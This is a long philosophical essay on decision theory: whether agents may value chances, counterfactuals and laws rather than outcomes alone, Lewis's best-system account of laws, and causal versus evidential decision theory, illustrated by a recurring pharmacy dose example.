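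Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a half chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose a half chance is worth 0.7 to each man. The toss is then worth 1.4 in total, while giving the good to one of them outright is worth 1. By Jeffrey's axiom, the 0.7 is an average of the value of winning and the value of losing, so the extra value must still be there after the toss. For example, winning might be worth 1 and losing 0.4, compared with 0 for someone who never had a chance.

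Their hypothesis is stronger than the example requires. It implies that Bobbie's half chance is worth 0.7 to him even if nobody else is involved. An official might instead care only that the two chances are equal, and have no view about what either chance is worth alone. Chance Neutrality fails in both cases.

### Allais's lotteries

Maurice Allais's example, from 1953, involves only one person's money. She draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and her prize depends on the lottery she has chosen. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), also by Stefánsson and Bradley, gives these payoffs:

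| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same in both lotteries, so they cancel out of an expected utility comparison. Preferring L2 to L1 then requires 0.11*u*($1m) to be greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0). Preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller. No utilities for the three prizes can satisfy both requirements.

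The preferences are consistent if the person also cares about her chance of getting nothing. Suppose $0 has desirability 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.5. If only the prizes matter, L1 is better than L2 by 0.04, and L3 is better than L4 by the same amount. Now suppose that a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing is worse for her than no risk by 0.10, but a 90 per cent risk is worse than an 89 per cent risk by only 0.005. L2 is then better than L1 by 0.06, while L3 is still better than L4 by 0.035.

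She also violates Chance Neutrality. If she chooses L1 and wins $1 million, the result is worth 0.9 to her, although the same money from L2 is worth 1. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a driver with a similar attitude. After getting home safely, he discovers that one of his wheels was so loose that only luck kept it on. He may regard the risk as bad even though nothing happened.

### What might have been

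In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson use facts about what would have happened, instead of chances, to explain the same two sets of preferences. A basic possibility is a list containing the actual world, followed by the world that would have been actual under each of several suppositions, such as the coin's landing tails. The agent can value the same actual events differently depending on the rest of the list.

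They illustrate Diamond's preference with an official who has one kidney for two patients and tosses a coin. The official thinks it is better for one patient to get the kidney on heads if the other would have got it on tails than if the same patient would have got it either way.

They explain the Allais preferences by appeal to regret. Someone who chooses L1 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when she could have had a prize for certain. Someone who chooses L3 and gets nothing would probably have got nothing from L4 either. (They use prizes of £2,400 and £2,500, but the structure is the same.) So L1 is worth less because of the option she turned down, not because of the risk she ran. We could distinguish the two explanations by removing L2 from the menu. Someone who dislikes the 1 per cent risk itself would value L1 as before, while someone who fears regret would have less reason to avoid L1.

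In this framework, an ordinary outcome-valuer satisfies preference actualism, which means that, given what actually happens, she is indifferent to what would have happened otherwise. Decision theorists have often conflated this condition with separability, which requires the value of what would happen in one event to be independent of what would happen in others. Paul Samuelson defended separability by arguing that if a coin lands heads, the prize for tails should not affect how we value the prize for heads. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the two conditions are distinct. Someone could care about what would have happened on tails, but care in the same way whatever happens on heads, in which case her preferences would be separable but not actualist.

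They also prove that, in their framework, an agent who maximises expected utility must treat what actually happens as no evidence about what would have happened otherwise. This is not always reasonable. If a prize is in one of two boxes and yours is empty, you can infer that you would have won by opening the other. They conclude that expected utility theory is too demanding to be a general theory of rationality. A defender could restrict the theory to cases where this kind of evidence is absent, but that would leave out many ordinary choices.

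Two laws can also give the same chances but differ in their counterfactuals. Suppose the dispensary gives the dose to whoever arrives first, and Ann's bus is certain to arrive before Bo's every day. Ann then has a chance of 1 of getting every dose, as she does under R. The history is the same too, but under the first-come law Bo would have got the dose if he had arrived first. Someone who prefers that law to R for this reason violates preference actualism but need not violate Chance Neutrality, so preference actualism is the better test for laws without chances.

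### Risk aversion as a desire

Economists usually call someone risk averse if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, she can only have this preference because each additional unit of the good is worth less to her. *What is Risk Aversion?* presents this as a confusion of two attitudes. In an example from Bengt Hansson, a professional gambler will not exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He doesn't dislike risk, but the second and third copies would be almost worthless to him. John Watkins described the opposite case, in which a person values every dollar equally but turns down favourable bets because he dislikes gambling.

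Once chances have their own desirabilities, we can represent the difference. Suppose someone values each dollar up to $100 equally. If a 50% chance of $100 is worth less to her than $50, she must dislike the risk itself. We can plot her attitude to risk as a curve by finding the guaranteed sum she values as much as each chance of winning $100.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that the median subject valued a 0.05 chance of $100 at $14, a 0.5 chance at $36 and a 0.95 chance at $78. If the subjects valued money linearly, they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones. But the data show only how the value of chances compares with the value of money. As Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge, the data do not determine the shape of either value curve.

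Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory (2013) represents attitudes to risk with a separate function *r*. A gamble with two prizes is worth the utility of the worse prize plus *r*(*p*) times the difference in utility between the prizes, where *p* is the probability of the better one. Someone who values money linearly but would pay at most $3 for an even chance of $10 has *r*(0.5) = 0.3. Buchak holds that *r* represents how an agent structures the pursuit of her aims, rather than a belief or a desire.

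Stefánsson and Bradley reply that risk aversion fits Buchak's own account of desire. We try to make the world fit our desires, and risk-averse people hedge their bets and refuse gambles to make their prospects safer. In their view, risk aversion is a desire for chances to be distributed in a certain way. They can also easily explain why a gambler might be neutral about risk in a casino but very cautious about his health, because he can have different desires about chances of money and chances of illness.

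The argument from hedging may not succeed. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility also arranges her bets to suit the way she weighs probabilities, but few people would call her weighing rule a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley could accept that the rule is a desire, since they regard indifference to chances as a substantive view about what matters. Buchak could respond that they have assumed what they set out to show.

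The dispensary example shows more clearly why a risk function is not enough. If a dose for Ann and a dose for Bo both have utility 1, then Law E is worth 1 + *r*(0.5) × 0 = 1, whatever *r* is. Law R is also worth 1. A risk function changes the weight an agent gives to the gap between prizes, but here there is no gap. Buchak's theory therefore cannot represent a preference for Law E over Law R unless we describe the outcomes differently, and *Counterfactual Desirability* raises the same objection using Diamond's example.

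Buchak rejects the first step in the proof of Linearity, in which the value of a lottery is an average weighted by the agent's credences. Her agent can be very cautious before the draw but not care about the earlier chances once she knows the result, so she is risk averse but still an outcome-valuer. Stefánsson and Bradley keep the first step and reject the second, so in their theory an agent who dislikes risk itself is a kind of law-valuer. Bradley uses the same approach to explain ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones.

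### Is it irrational to value chances?

*Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives an example that favours Chance Neutrality. Someone finds a lottery ticket and does not know whether it comes from a large lottery or a small one. It is rational for her to hope that it comes from the small one, because it would then have a better chance of winning. But once she knows it has won, it seems irrational to keep hoping for this.

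Stefánsson and Bradley give examples that suggest the opposite. A father has a spare watch and announces that he will give it to one of his two children. The other child, who does not particularly want the watch, is outraged but is satisfied when the father agrees to toss a coin. An opponent could say that the child wants fair treatment and values the chance only as a means to it. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that having the chance is part of being treated fairly. An opponent could also say that a mountain climber who wants some danger wants it only for the excitement. They answer that she would value an equally exciting simulated climb much less.

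These examples are compatible with the lottery ticket example. Most people want a ticket only for the money, so they have no reason to care about its earlier chance after it wins, but it doesn't follow that nobody may care about the earlier chance of anything. Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk that never materialises can be bad for someone. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson discusses Beth, who lives her whole life with a dangerous heart condition that never affects her and that she never discovers, and defends the view that such a risk can itself be a harm.

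Stefánsson and Bradley also argue indirectly that rationality does not require Chance Neutrality. If it did, then, given the Principal Principle, it would also require Linearity, and they use a theorem of Matthew Rabin's to argue that it does not require Linearity. Suppose that someone always refuses an even bet to lose $10 or win $11, however rich she is. If her values are linear in chances, the eleventh dollar above her current wealth can be worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth-last dollar she already has. The same reasoning applies each time she becomes $21 richer, so the 200th extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, as much as that tenth-last dollar. The value of extra dollars falls so quickly that she should refuse an even bet to lose $145 or win an infinite amount.

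Such extreme caution seems absurd, but refusing small bets does not. Stefánsson and Bradley need only the possibility of a rational person who refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, so it would not matter if few people did. A more serious difficulty is that their argument assumes Jeffrey's axiom, so it has force only for people who already accept Jeffrey's theory. Someone who finds Rabin's result convincing could follow Buchak in rejecting that axiom and keep Chance Neutrality.

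Another objection is that people who value chances cannot carry out their own plans. Suppose the coin has landed for Bo, and the pharmacist can either give him the dose or toss again. In the morning, she preferred a toss to giving the dose to either patient outright. If her choice should depend only on what could still happen, she is in the same position now, so she should toss again, and may never hand over the dose. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that someone who values chances can reasonably reject this assumption about what her choice should depend on. The pharmacist can say that both patients have already had an equal chance today, so she has no reason to repeat the toss.

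Rationality may still limit how people value chances. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley (2025) defends a principle called Monotonicity: if one of two exclusive and exhaustive outcomes is better than the other, a higher chance of the better outcome is preferable to a lower one. A law-valuer can violate this seemingly obvious principle. Suppose Ann's need is slightly greater than Bo's, so that a dose is worth 1.1 if it goes to her and 1 if it goes to him, and the law-valuer adds 3 if E holds. She gives equal probability to E, to R, on which Ann is certain to get the dose, and to a third hypothesis, on which Bo is certain to get it. The news that Ann gets the dose then has desirability 2.1, and the news that Bo gets it has desirability 2. By Monotonicity, she should prefer R to E, but R is worth 1.1 to her and E is worth 4.05.

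Bradley makes room for concern about fairness by allowing the desirability of an outcome to depend on whether the act that produced it was fair, honourable or risky. The law-valuer can therefore satisfy Monotonicity if the better outcome is that someone gets the dose after a fair draw, not simply that Ann gets it.

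## Is valuing a law only valuing outcomes under another description?

Bradley kept Monotonicity by counting the fair draw as part of the outcome. The same move works for almost any preference, so a law-valuer who ranks "a dose under E" above "a dose under R" is ranking outcomes like everyone else. But if every agent is an outcome-valuer when outcomes are described fully enough, the term "outcome-valuer" excludes nobody. A different doubt comes from Lewis's account of laws, on which two worlds cannot differ in their laws unless they also differ in what happens. If he is right, anyone who wants a certain law to hold wants events to go a certain way.

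### Writing the law into the outcome

Moral philosophers call this kind of redescription "consequentializing": taking a theory that seems to be about something other than consequences and looking for a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, examine when this is possible. They represent a theory's verdicts by a function that selects the permissible options in each context of choice. On the usual definition, the theory can take a consequentialist form if there is a single ranking of the options on which the permissible options in every context are the highest-ranked ones available.

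Some sensible theories fail this test. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one, but if the big slice has gone, she may take only the small one. No ranking of the slices fits both cases, because the medium and small slices have to tie in the first case and the small one has to rank higher in the second.

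We could describe the medium slice differently depending on what else is on the plate. But if we include the whole context in every option's description, no option appears in two contexts, and some ranking will fit any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List call such a ranking "completely uninformative".

The law-valuer's redescribed outcome, "a dose for Ann under E", can appear in many different choices, and someone who always ranks it above "a dose for Ann under R" has a definite and fairly demanding preference. So the redescription succeeds, apart from the impossible acts it creates in Savage's theory. But this doesn't show that the law-valuer and the dose-counter care about the same things.

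Dietrich and List represent a theory in a way that preserves that difference. They specify which properties matter in each context and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. Suppose an official can choose the law for the dispensary. If she is a law-valuer, the property that matters is an equal chance for each patient every day. If she wants an even split, it is the chance that each patient gets one dose. She chooses E over R in either case, and the two motives lead to different choices only when strict alternation is also available. Dietrich and List stress that theories can agree in their verdicts while giving different reasons for them.

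Some theories agree about every possible choice, and philosophers dispute whether their remaining differences matter. Jamie Dreier thinks they don't matter much. Dietrich and List compare his attitude to that of an instrumentalist about science, who sees no point in choosing between theories with the same observable predictions. They think anyone who cares about the reasons for an act should disagree with him.

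Their definition of consequentialism, however, does not match the distinction between valuing outcomes and valuing laws. They call a theory consequentialist if the only properties that matter are ones the options have independently of the context. For the official, equal chances are a property of an option, so she can value only laws and still be a consequentialist. A pharmacist who values the law but cannot change it is not a consequentialist in this sense, because the law is then part of the context. In both cases, the law-valuer and the dose-counter differ in which properties matter to them.

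### Relative to what counts as a consequence

*Consequentialism in dynamic games* begins with a quarrel. You have decided to walk out on your friend Barbara, but not whether to slam the door. You would slam it if you thought she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and leave quietly otherwise. If the consequences are only the moves that you and Barbara actually make, you are not a consequentialist, because you care about something she never did, but you are one if the consequences also include what she would have done.

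The paper therefore defines consequentialism relative to a "consequence structure", which specifies the possible consequences and which of them follows from each combination of the players' strategies. Each player has her own structure, containing whatever she thinks important. A player is a consequentialist relative to a structure if her ranking of two strategies depends only on how probable each makes the consequences in it.

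Once the structure is fixed, this definition excludes some agents. Suppose the official can install E or keep an old law under which the same patient gets the dose every day. She does not know whether that patient is Ann or Bo, and has a credence of 1/2 in each. If the only consequence is who gets today's dose, her two options give the consequences the same probabilities, so a consequentialist must be indifferent. A law-valuer prefers E, and counts as a consequentialist only if we add the law to the list of consequences. Every agent is a consequentialist under some structure, but we can still ask whether an agent is one under a given structure.

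Adding the law to the list also doesn't guarantee that utilities for the new consequences will represent her preferences. The paper describes a three-player game in which a player cares only about consequences but has no such utilities. If she had them, the strength of her preference for *x* over *y* plus that of her preference for *y* over *z* would equal that of her preference for *x* over *z*, and in this game it doesn't. Under some technical assumptions, a player who cares only about consequences does have such utilities in simpler games, such as those in which everyone sees all earlier moves.

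### Values that add up event by event

Instead of listing what an outcome-valuer may care about, we can restrict the form of her utility function. Let *x*₁ be what happens on day 1, *x*₂ what happens on day 2, and so on. Her utility is separable over events if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one event:

U(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The dose-counter satisfies this condition, with a term of 1 for every day on which a patient gets a dose. So does a friend of Ann's who adds 1 for each of Ann's doses and nothing for Bo's. (Samuelson's separability concerned alternative results of a single toss. These are events that all take place.)

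Two days are enough to test the condition. If a person's utility is separable, then

U(Ann, Ann) + U(Bo, Bo) = U(Ann, Bo) + U(Bo, Ann),

because both sides add up the same four terms. Someone who assigns 1 to each of the mixed histories and 0 to the others gets 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so no choice of terms can represent her values.

The condition also limits how an agent may choose under uncertainty. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an agent with separable utility needs to know only how probable each result is on each day, not how the days are related. Under both E and the old law with the unknown favourite, the official thinks each patient has a probability of 1/2 of getting the dose on any given day. If her utility is separable, she must be indifferent between the two laws, whatever its terms are, even though the probability that Ann gets every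 dose over twenty days is about one in a million under E and 1/2 under the old law. If she would give up even a little to have E, her utility is not separable.

A law-valuer who assigns 1 to each dose and adds 3 if E is in force fails the condition, because no single day's event settles whether E is in force. The restriction would become empty again if "E is in force" counted as an event, so events must be local, such as who gets a dose at a certain place and time.

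The restriction excludes more people than the original definition of an outcome-valuer. Someone who wants an even split or dislikes long waits cares only about what happens. But how much either person values a dose for Bo today depends on who got yesterday's, so neither has a separable utility. The law-valuer differs from both because she still prefers E to R when the whole history is fixed. Dietrich and List mention a related contrast between atomistic and holistic theories, which concerns how properties weigh against each other rather than which ones matter.

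### Laws as the best summary

Whether we can hold a whole history fixed and vary the law depends on what laws are. Lewis thought of the world as an enormous arrangement of particular local facts, usually called the Humean mosaic after David Hume. *Humean Supervenience* (Loewer 1996) quotes his thesis: "There is no difference without difference in the arrangement of qualities." On this view, laws and chances can't differ unless the arrangement does.

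In *Accept no substitutes*, Sider describes Lewis's account of laws as a competition between systems of true sentences, each including everything that follows logically from it. The systems are judged on strength, which is how much information they give about the world, and on simplicity. "Everything is self-identical" is simple but gives almost no information, while a point-by-point description of the universe is complete but hopelessly complicated. The laws are the members of the system that best balances strength and simplicity, or perhaps only its general statements.

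Lewis had to restrict the language in which the systems are compared. Otherwise someone could invent a predicate *F* that applies only to things in worlds exactly like ours, and the single short sentence "everything is *F*" would be the best system. He required the predicates to stand for perfectly natural properties, which are roughly the fundamental ones.

The mosaic contains no chances, but a system can include them. Chen explains that Lewis's followers allow a system to have a probability distribution among its axioms. They also judge such a system by its fit, which is how probable it makes the events that actually occur.

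Suppose a world consists only of the dispensary's first twenty days, and Ann gets eleven doses and Bo nine, in no obvious order. E gives this exact sequence a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, as it does every other exact sequence. A rival system that gives Ann a 0.55 chance each day makes the sequence about 1.1 times as probable. E is probably still the better system, because that improvement in fit is tiny and 1/2 is arguably a simpler number than 0.55.

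Now suppose Ann gets all twenty doses. E gives this sequence the same probability, about one in a million. R easily beats E here because it is at least as simple, specifies exactly who gets each dose, and gives the sequence a probability of 1.

### Twenty doses for Ann

Lewis's opponents think a law is more than its place in a summary. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, Chen (2022) contrasts Lewis's approach with his own minimal primitivism, which holds that laws govern the world and exist over and above its contents. In *The Nomic Likelihood Account of Laws*, Meacham (2022) derives both laws and chances from a single fundamental relation. Propensity theorists hold that a chance is a situation's tendency to produce a certain result.

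Someone who believes in governing laws can describe two worlds in which Ann gets all twenty doses, one where E governs the dispensary and Ann was extremely lucky, and one where R governs it. A law-valuer can prefer the first world, even though she will rarely believe she lives in it. If she began with equal credences in E and R, her credence in E is now about one in a million. Her preference does not depend on which world she thinks is actual.

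A standard example against Lewis uses worlds that contain no events. An empty spacetime is compatible with general relativity, but also with special relativity plus some other law of gravitation. Many philosophers think these are two different possibilities. If they are right, a pure law-valuer could prefer one empty universe to another.

A follower of Lewis cannot have either preference. She thinks no world has both twenty doses for Ann as its whole history and E as its law. E gives that history a positive chance, but if it happened, E would not be the law. Lewis called such futures "undermining". As Jenann Ismael points out in *Humean Disillusion* (2023), his view implies that a chance law rules out some futures that it gives a non-zero probability. If a follower of Lewis wants E to hold, she has to hope that Ann does not get every dose, because that run would help to make E false. Someone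 who believes in governing laws would see the run only as evidence against E.

She can reply that a real dispensary is a very small part of the world. People have tossed coins many millions of times, and the best summary of all those tosses may well give each one an even chance, including the twenty that Ann won. She can then say that Bo had a chance every day despite losing every time, and she can prefer this world to one where Ann gets the same twenty doses under R.

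But her two worlds have histories that differ in what coins and pharmacists do elsewhere. Her preference for E is about how the twenty doses fit into the larger pattern. That seems a strange thing for Bo to care about, since if he complains that he never had a chance, he is presumably not complaining about coins in other towns.

On Lewis's view, to value E is to value a pattern. In the twenty-day world, a pure law-valuer might assign 1 to every history whose best summary gives the patients equal chances and 0 to every other history. Her preferences depend only on what happens, so strictly speaking she is an outcome-valuer. She still differs greatly from the dose-counter, because her utility is not separable over events. If Ann has eleven doses and Bo nine, moving one of Bo's doses to Ann would probably leave E as the best summary and the law-valuer's utility unchanged. In a history where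 E is barely the best summary, the same change could reduce her utility from 1 to 0.

She also can no longer value E as the source of the even spread of doses. If laws govern events, E can explain that evenness, and someone could value it for that reason. On the summary view, according to Chen, the patterns in the mosaic have no ultimate explanation, because they are what makes the laws true.

Lewis would also ask his opponents for a reason. In *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, Loewer quotes Lewis's challenge to those who posit "un-Humean whatnots". Lewis told them not to call anything "chance" until they had shown that knowing about it could constrain rational credence. He could dimly see how knowing about frequencies and symmetries might do this, but not how knowing about a special relation between universals could.

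A similar question arises about desire. If two worlds agree about every dose, every coin toss and every feeling, why should anyone care which laws lie behind them? The law-valuer is in a stronger position on desire than on credence. A theory of chance has to explain why ignoring the chances when forming beliefs would be a mistake. She needs no such explanation for her preference, because she can prefer E without claiming that everyone else should.

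Believers in governing laws may also seem to have trouble explaining how we know which laws hold, since they think that worlds with different laws can look exactly alike. Chen argues that Lewis's followers are no better off, because both sides have to treat simplicity as a fundamental guide to the laws. After twenty doses for Ann, both would presumably settle on R.

### Why care about the best summary?

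Even if valuing a law is valuing a pattern, the mosaic contains countless patterns, and Lewis's followers need to say why the best summary deserves special attention. Blanchard, in *Best-System Laws, Explanation, and Unification*, thinks their opponents have an easy answer. If laws are fundamental features of reality that govern how nature behaves, it is no surprise that physicists look for them. Lewis's followers need another answer, and the obvious one is that knowing the laws is useful.

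Critics had complained that Lewis's standards of simplicity and strength reflect human interests. Friend (2022), in *The Humean pragmatic turn and the case for revisionary best systems accounts*, credits Ned Hall with turning this into an advantage. Hall replied that everyone uses such standards when looking for laws, and only Lewis's account can explain why they work, since it takes a law to be whatever meets them. He suggested asking which facts would be the most appropriate targets of inquiry for creatures with our needs and limitations.

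Bo's case shows how knowing a law can be useful. Suppose a dose is worth 1 to him, making a trip to the dispensary is worth −0.3, and he thinks E and R equally likely. His probability of getting a dose on any day is 0.25, so a trip is worth 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 overall, and he stays at home. If he could find out which law holds, he would go every day under E, gaining 0.2 a day on average, and never go under R. Finding out therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a day to him.

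A list of who will get each dose would be worth more. With it, Bo would go only on the days when he was going to get one, which is worth 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 a day. But nobody can give him the list, and he could not remember one that covered years. He can learn the law from past results and remember it easily. In this example, all the value of knowing the law comes from the doses it helps him get.

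In *From Nomic Humeanism to Normative Relativism*, Verónica Gómez Sánchez challenges the general form of this explanation, which holds that laws are especially valuable to agents like us because they efficiently encode a lot of valuable information about particular facts in a tractable format. She argues that the general principle behind it conflicts with our best account of practical rationality. After rejecting several ways to remove the conflict, she concludes that Lewis's followers may have to give up on finding a non-circular explanation of why information about laws is valuable.

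One response relies more on the limits of real agents. Ismael, in *The Tension in Humeanism*, starts from a puzzle. On Lewis's view, anyone who knew for certain what the laws are would know the whole pattern of events and would not need laws to predict it, while anyone who needs laws does not know what they are. She answers that laws are worth thinking about for creatures like us, who know a good deal about the past and very little about the future. The world is regular enough for us to form beliefs about its general patterns, and neither what happens next nor what one person decides affects those patterns much.

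This convincingly explains why Bo needs E and cannot have the list. But Hildebrand, in *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism*, objects to versions of Lewis's view that define the best system by our goals, abilities and limitations. These notions are modal. What Bo is able to remember, for example, goes beyond what he does remember. Lewis's followers hoped to describe the world using only non-modal facts, so they can't take abilities for granted when they explain what laws are.

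Lewis's followers also disagree about how far usefulness should shape the definition of a law. Dorst's *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (2018) develops a theory meant to explain why creatures like us are interested in discovering laws. Friend thinks such revisions are unnecessary, because simplicity and strength already explain much of why laws are useful. His defence may save Lewis's original definition, but it does not obviously help against Gómez Sánchez, since a simple and strong system encodes a lot of information efficiently.

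Blanchard doubts that usefulness is the right explanation. Physicists want laws that could in principle predict everything a rock on a desk will do, even though nobody could ever gather the information needed. The rule that heavy objects on a stable surface stay put unless pushed is much more useful, but physicists do not count it as fundamental. Nor do they count the second law of thermodynamics as fundamental, although it lets anyone easily predict that a cup of coffee will cool. Blanchard proposes that the best system is the one with the most explanatory power, where explaining means unifying many facts. This looks like the most promising reply to Gómez Sánchez, because it does not make a law's value depend on how conveniently it packages information. Anyone who thinks that a summary cannot explain the facts it summarises will reject this reply.

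Lewis's followers could also accept Gómez Sánchez's conclusion and treat an interest in laws as basic. That would be a setback for an account of why science looks for laws, but it matters less for a law-valuer, because Gómez Sánchez's argument is about the value of knowing which laws hold, whichever they are. Bo can use that knowledge without caring which law holds, and a law-valuer can want E to hold even if she will never find out whether it does.

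A more awkward problem for the law-valuer is that the best summary may depend on who is judging. Take the history in which Ann gets eleven doses and Bo nine. People who care a little more about fit and a little less about round numbers would summarise it by giving Ann a chance of 0.55, and for them E would not be the law. Sider compares communities with different standards to Brooklyn subcultures that each use "cool song" for whatever suits their own taste. Lewis hoped that in our world one system would be best by any reasonable standard. If he was wrong, two people who both want the patients to have equal chances could agree about every event in history and still disagree about whether the chances were equal.

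## What should an agent do if it cannot change the laws it values?

Most people assume that no single person can change the laws of the world, whether those laws govern events or summarise them. A pharmacist who prefers Law E to Law R may therefore have to choose how to act without being able to bring E about. Causal and evidential decision theorists give her different advice.

### Why every act scores the same

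David Lewis stated CDT in terms of dependency hypotheses. Each one is a full account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. In the version that *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* uses, the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A, K).

The sum runs over all dependency hypotheses K. Cr(K) is the agent's credence in K, and u(A, K) is the utility of the outcome if she does A and K is true. She may choose any act whose value is at least as high as every alternative's.

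For a pure law-valuer, utility depends only on which law holds. If her acts do not affect the law, then each K comes with a law that stays the same whatever she does. We can write v(K) for the value of that law, and the formula becomes

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × v(K).

The act no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every act has the same value. Suppose the pharmacist has a credence of 0.6 in E, which is worth 1 to her, and 0.4 in R, which is worth 0. Serving the patients and burning down the dispensary are then both worth 0.6 to her.

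She can still choose, because CDT permits all of her acts. But the law she values gives her no reason to pick one over another, so any other preference, even a slight one, will determine her choice. If she also adds 1 to an outcome's value for each dose a patient gets, she will act exactly like a dose-counter. Her concern for the law can affect her choices only if it changes how much she values particular outcomes, as it does for someone who values a dose four times as much under E.

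### Giving as good news

Under EDT, acts that have no effect on the law can still differ in value, because they can be evidence about it. Suppose a passer-by asks the pharmacist for his bus fare. Let G be the law that people in her position tend to give. Each of them has a 0.9 chance of giving if G holds and a 0.3 chance if it does not. Her credence in G is 0.5. She assigns a value of 1 to G holding and -0.1 to giving, and she does not care whether this particular man gets home.

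Her credence that she will give is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If she gives, her credence in G should rise to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If she refuses, it should fall to 0.05/0.4 = 0.125.

| | Credence in G after the act | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Refuse | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

So she should give under EDT and refuse under CDT. A follower of EDT would give even if it cost her 0.6.

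The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, the standard test of the two theories. In the version in Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, you receive a closed box and may also take $1,000 from an open one. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted your choice, and the closed box contains $1,000,000 only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000. If you are 99 per cent confident that she predicted correctly, whichever option you choose, EDT values leaving the $1,000 at $990,000 and taking it at $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the million is already either in the box or not, so you should take the extra $1,000. In the pharmacist's case, G corresponds to the million and the 0.1 to the thousand.

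Kment discusses an argument, adapted from Robert Nozick, that she is giving out of wishful thinking. If she knew that G held, she would refuse, since refusing would be worth 1 and giving 0.9. She would also refuse if she knew that G did not hold, since refusing would be worth 0 and giving −0.1. She can therefore be sure that a better-informed version of herself would refuse, and it seems reasonable to do the same.

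A follower of EDT can answer that givers do better on average. Among a thousand pharmacists with accurate credences like hers, we should expect about 600 to give, 450 of them in worlds where G holds. Of the 400 who refuse, only about 50 will be in such worlds. But each of those 450 givers would have been 0.1 better off refusing, because G would have held anyway.

Kment uses "wishful thinking" for a different mistake, which is considering situations in which a fact you know to be outside your influence fails to hold. EDT does not require that mistake. Once the pharmacist is certain of G, neither act can change her credence in it, so she keeps her money. She gives only while she is unsure. Even so, there is something suspicious about the evidence she is buying. She would learn far more about G from a survey of a thousand other people, but she could not choose its result the way she can choose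 what her own act will indicate. She wants G to hold, and the 0.1 does nothing to bring that about.

The two theories may also agree more often than the table implies. Suppose that G makes people give by making them feel generous, and that the pharmacist notices this feeling before she decides, which raises her credence in G to 0.75. If giving is no further evidence of G, then under EDT giving is worth 0.65 and refusing is worth 0.75, so she should refuse. The theories still disagree only if her act is evidence of G beyond everything she can observe about herself beforehand.

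### Betting on the laws

Because G fixes only chances, the pharmacist can give or refuse whether or not G holds. Deterministic laws, together with the complete state of the world at any one time, settle what happens at every other time, including what the pharmacist does. *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (Arif Ahmed, 2013) uses such laws to construct a case against CDT, known as Betting on the Laws.

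A scientist has strong evidence for L, a system of deterministic laws, and is almost certain that L is true. She must end her paper by either endorsing or denying L. She cares only about being right, so being right has utility 1 and being wrong has utility 0. Obviously she should endorse L, yet a popular form of CDT permits her to deny it, and usually requires her to.

This form of CDT uses counterfactuals to express what depends on what, so the value of endorsing L is her credence that she would be right if she endorsed it. On Lewis's account, what would happen if she did something is what happens in the most similar possible worlds in which she does it. These worlds share the actual past until just before the act, when a "small miracle", a violation of the actual laws such as the firing of an extra neuron, makes her do it.

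Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. The past and L together determined that she would. If she had denied L and the past had been the same, L would have been false, so she would have been right to deny it. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had endorsed it and the past had been the same, L would again have been false, so she would have been wrong. Ahmed's proof generalises this reasoning to show that whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it.

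Suppose her credence in L is 0.99, she thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny L whether or not it is true, and she thinks that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. Endorsing L would be correct only if L is true and she does in fact endorse it, and her credence in that is 0.495. Denying L would be correct in that same case and also if L is false, so her credence that denying would be correct is 0.505. Denying L therefore has the higher value, although she is 99 per cent sure L is true. Ahmed argues that this objection applies to every existing version of CDT, and that causal decision theorists can escape it only by changing the theory in a way that makes free choice incompatible with determinism.

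The same feature of counterfactuals undermines the indifference result. Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) describes Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a deterministic law that is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, he would have spent his whole career defending a falsehood. A pure law-valuer who accepts this account will think that whether the law she values is true depends on everything she does.

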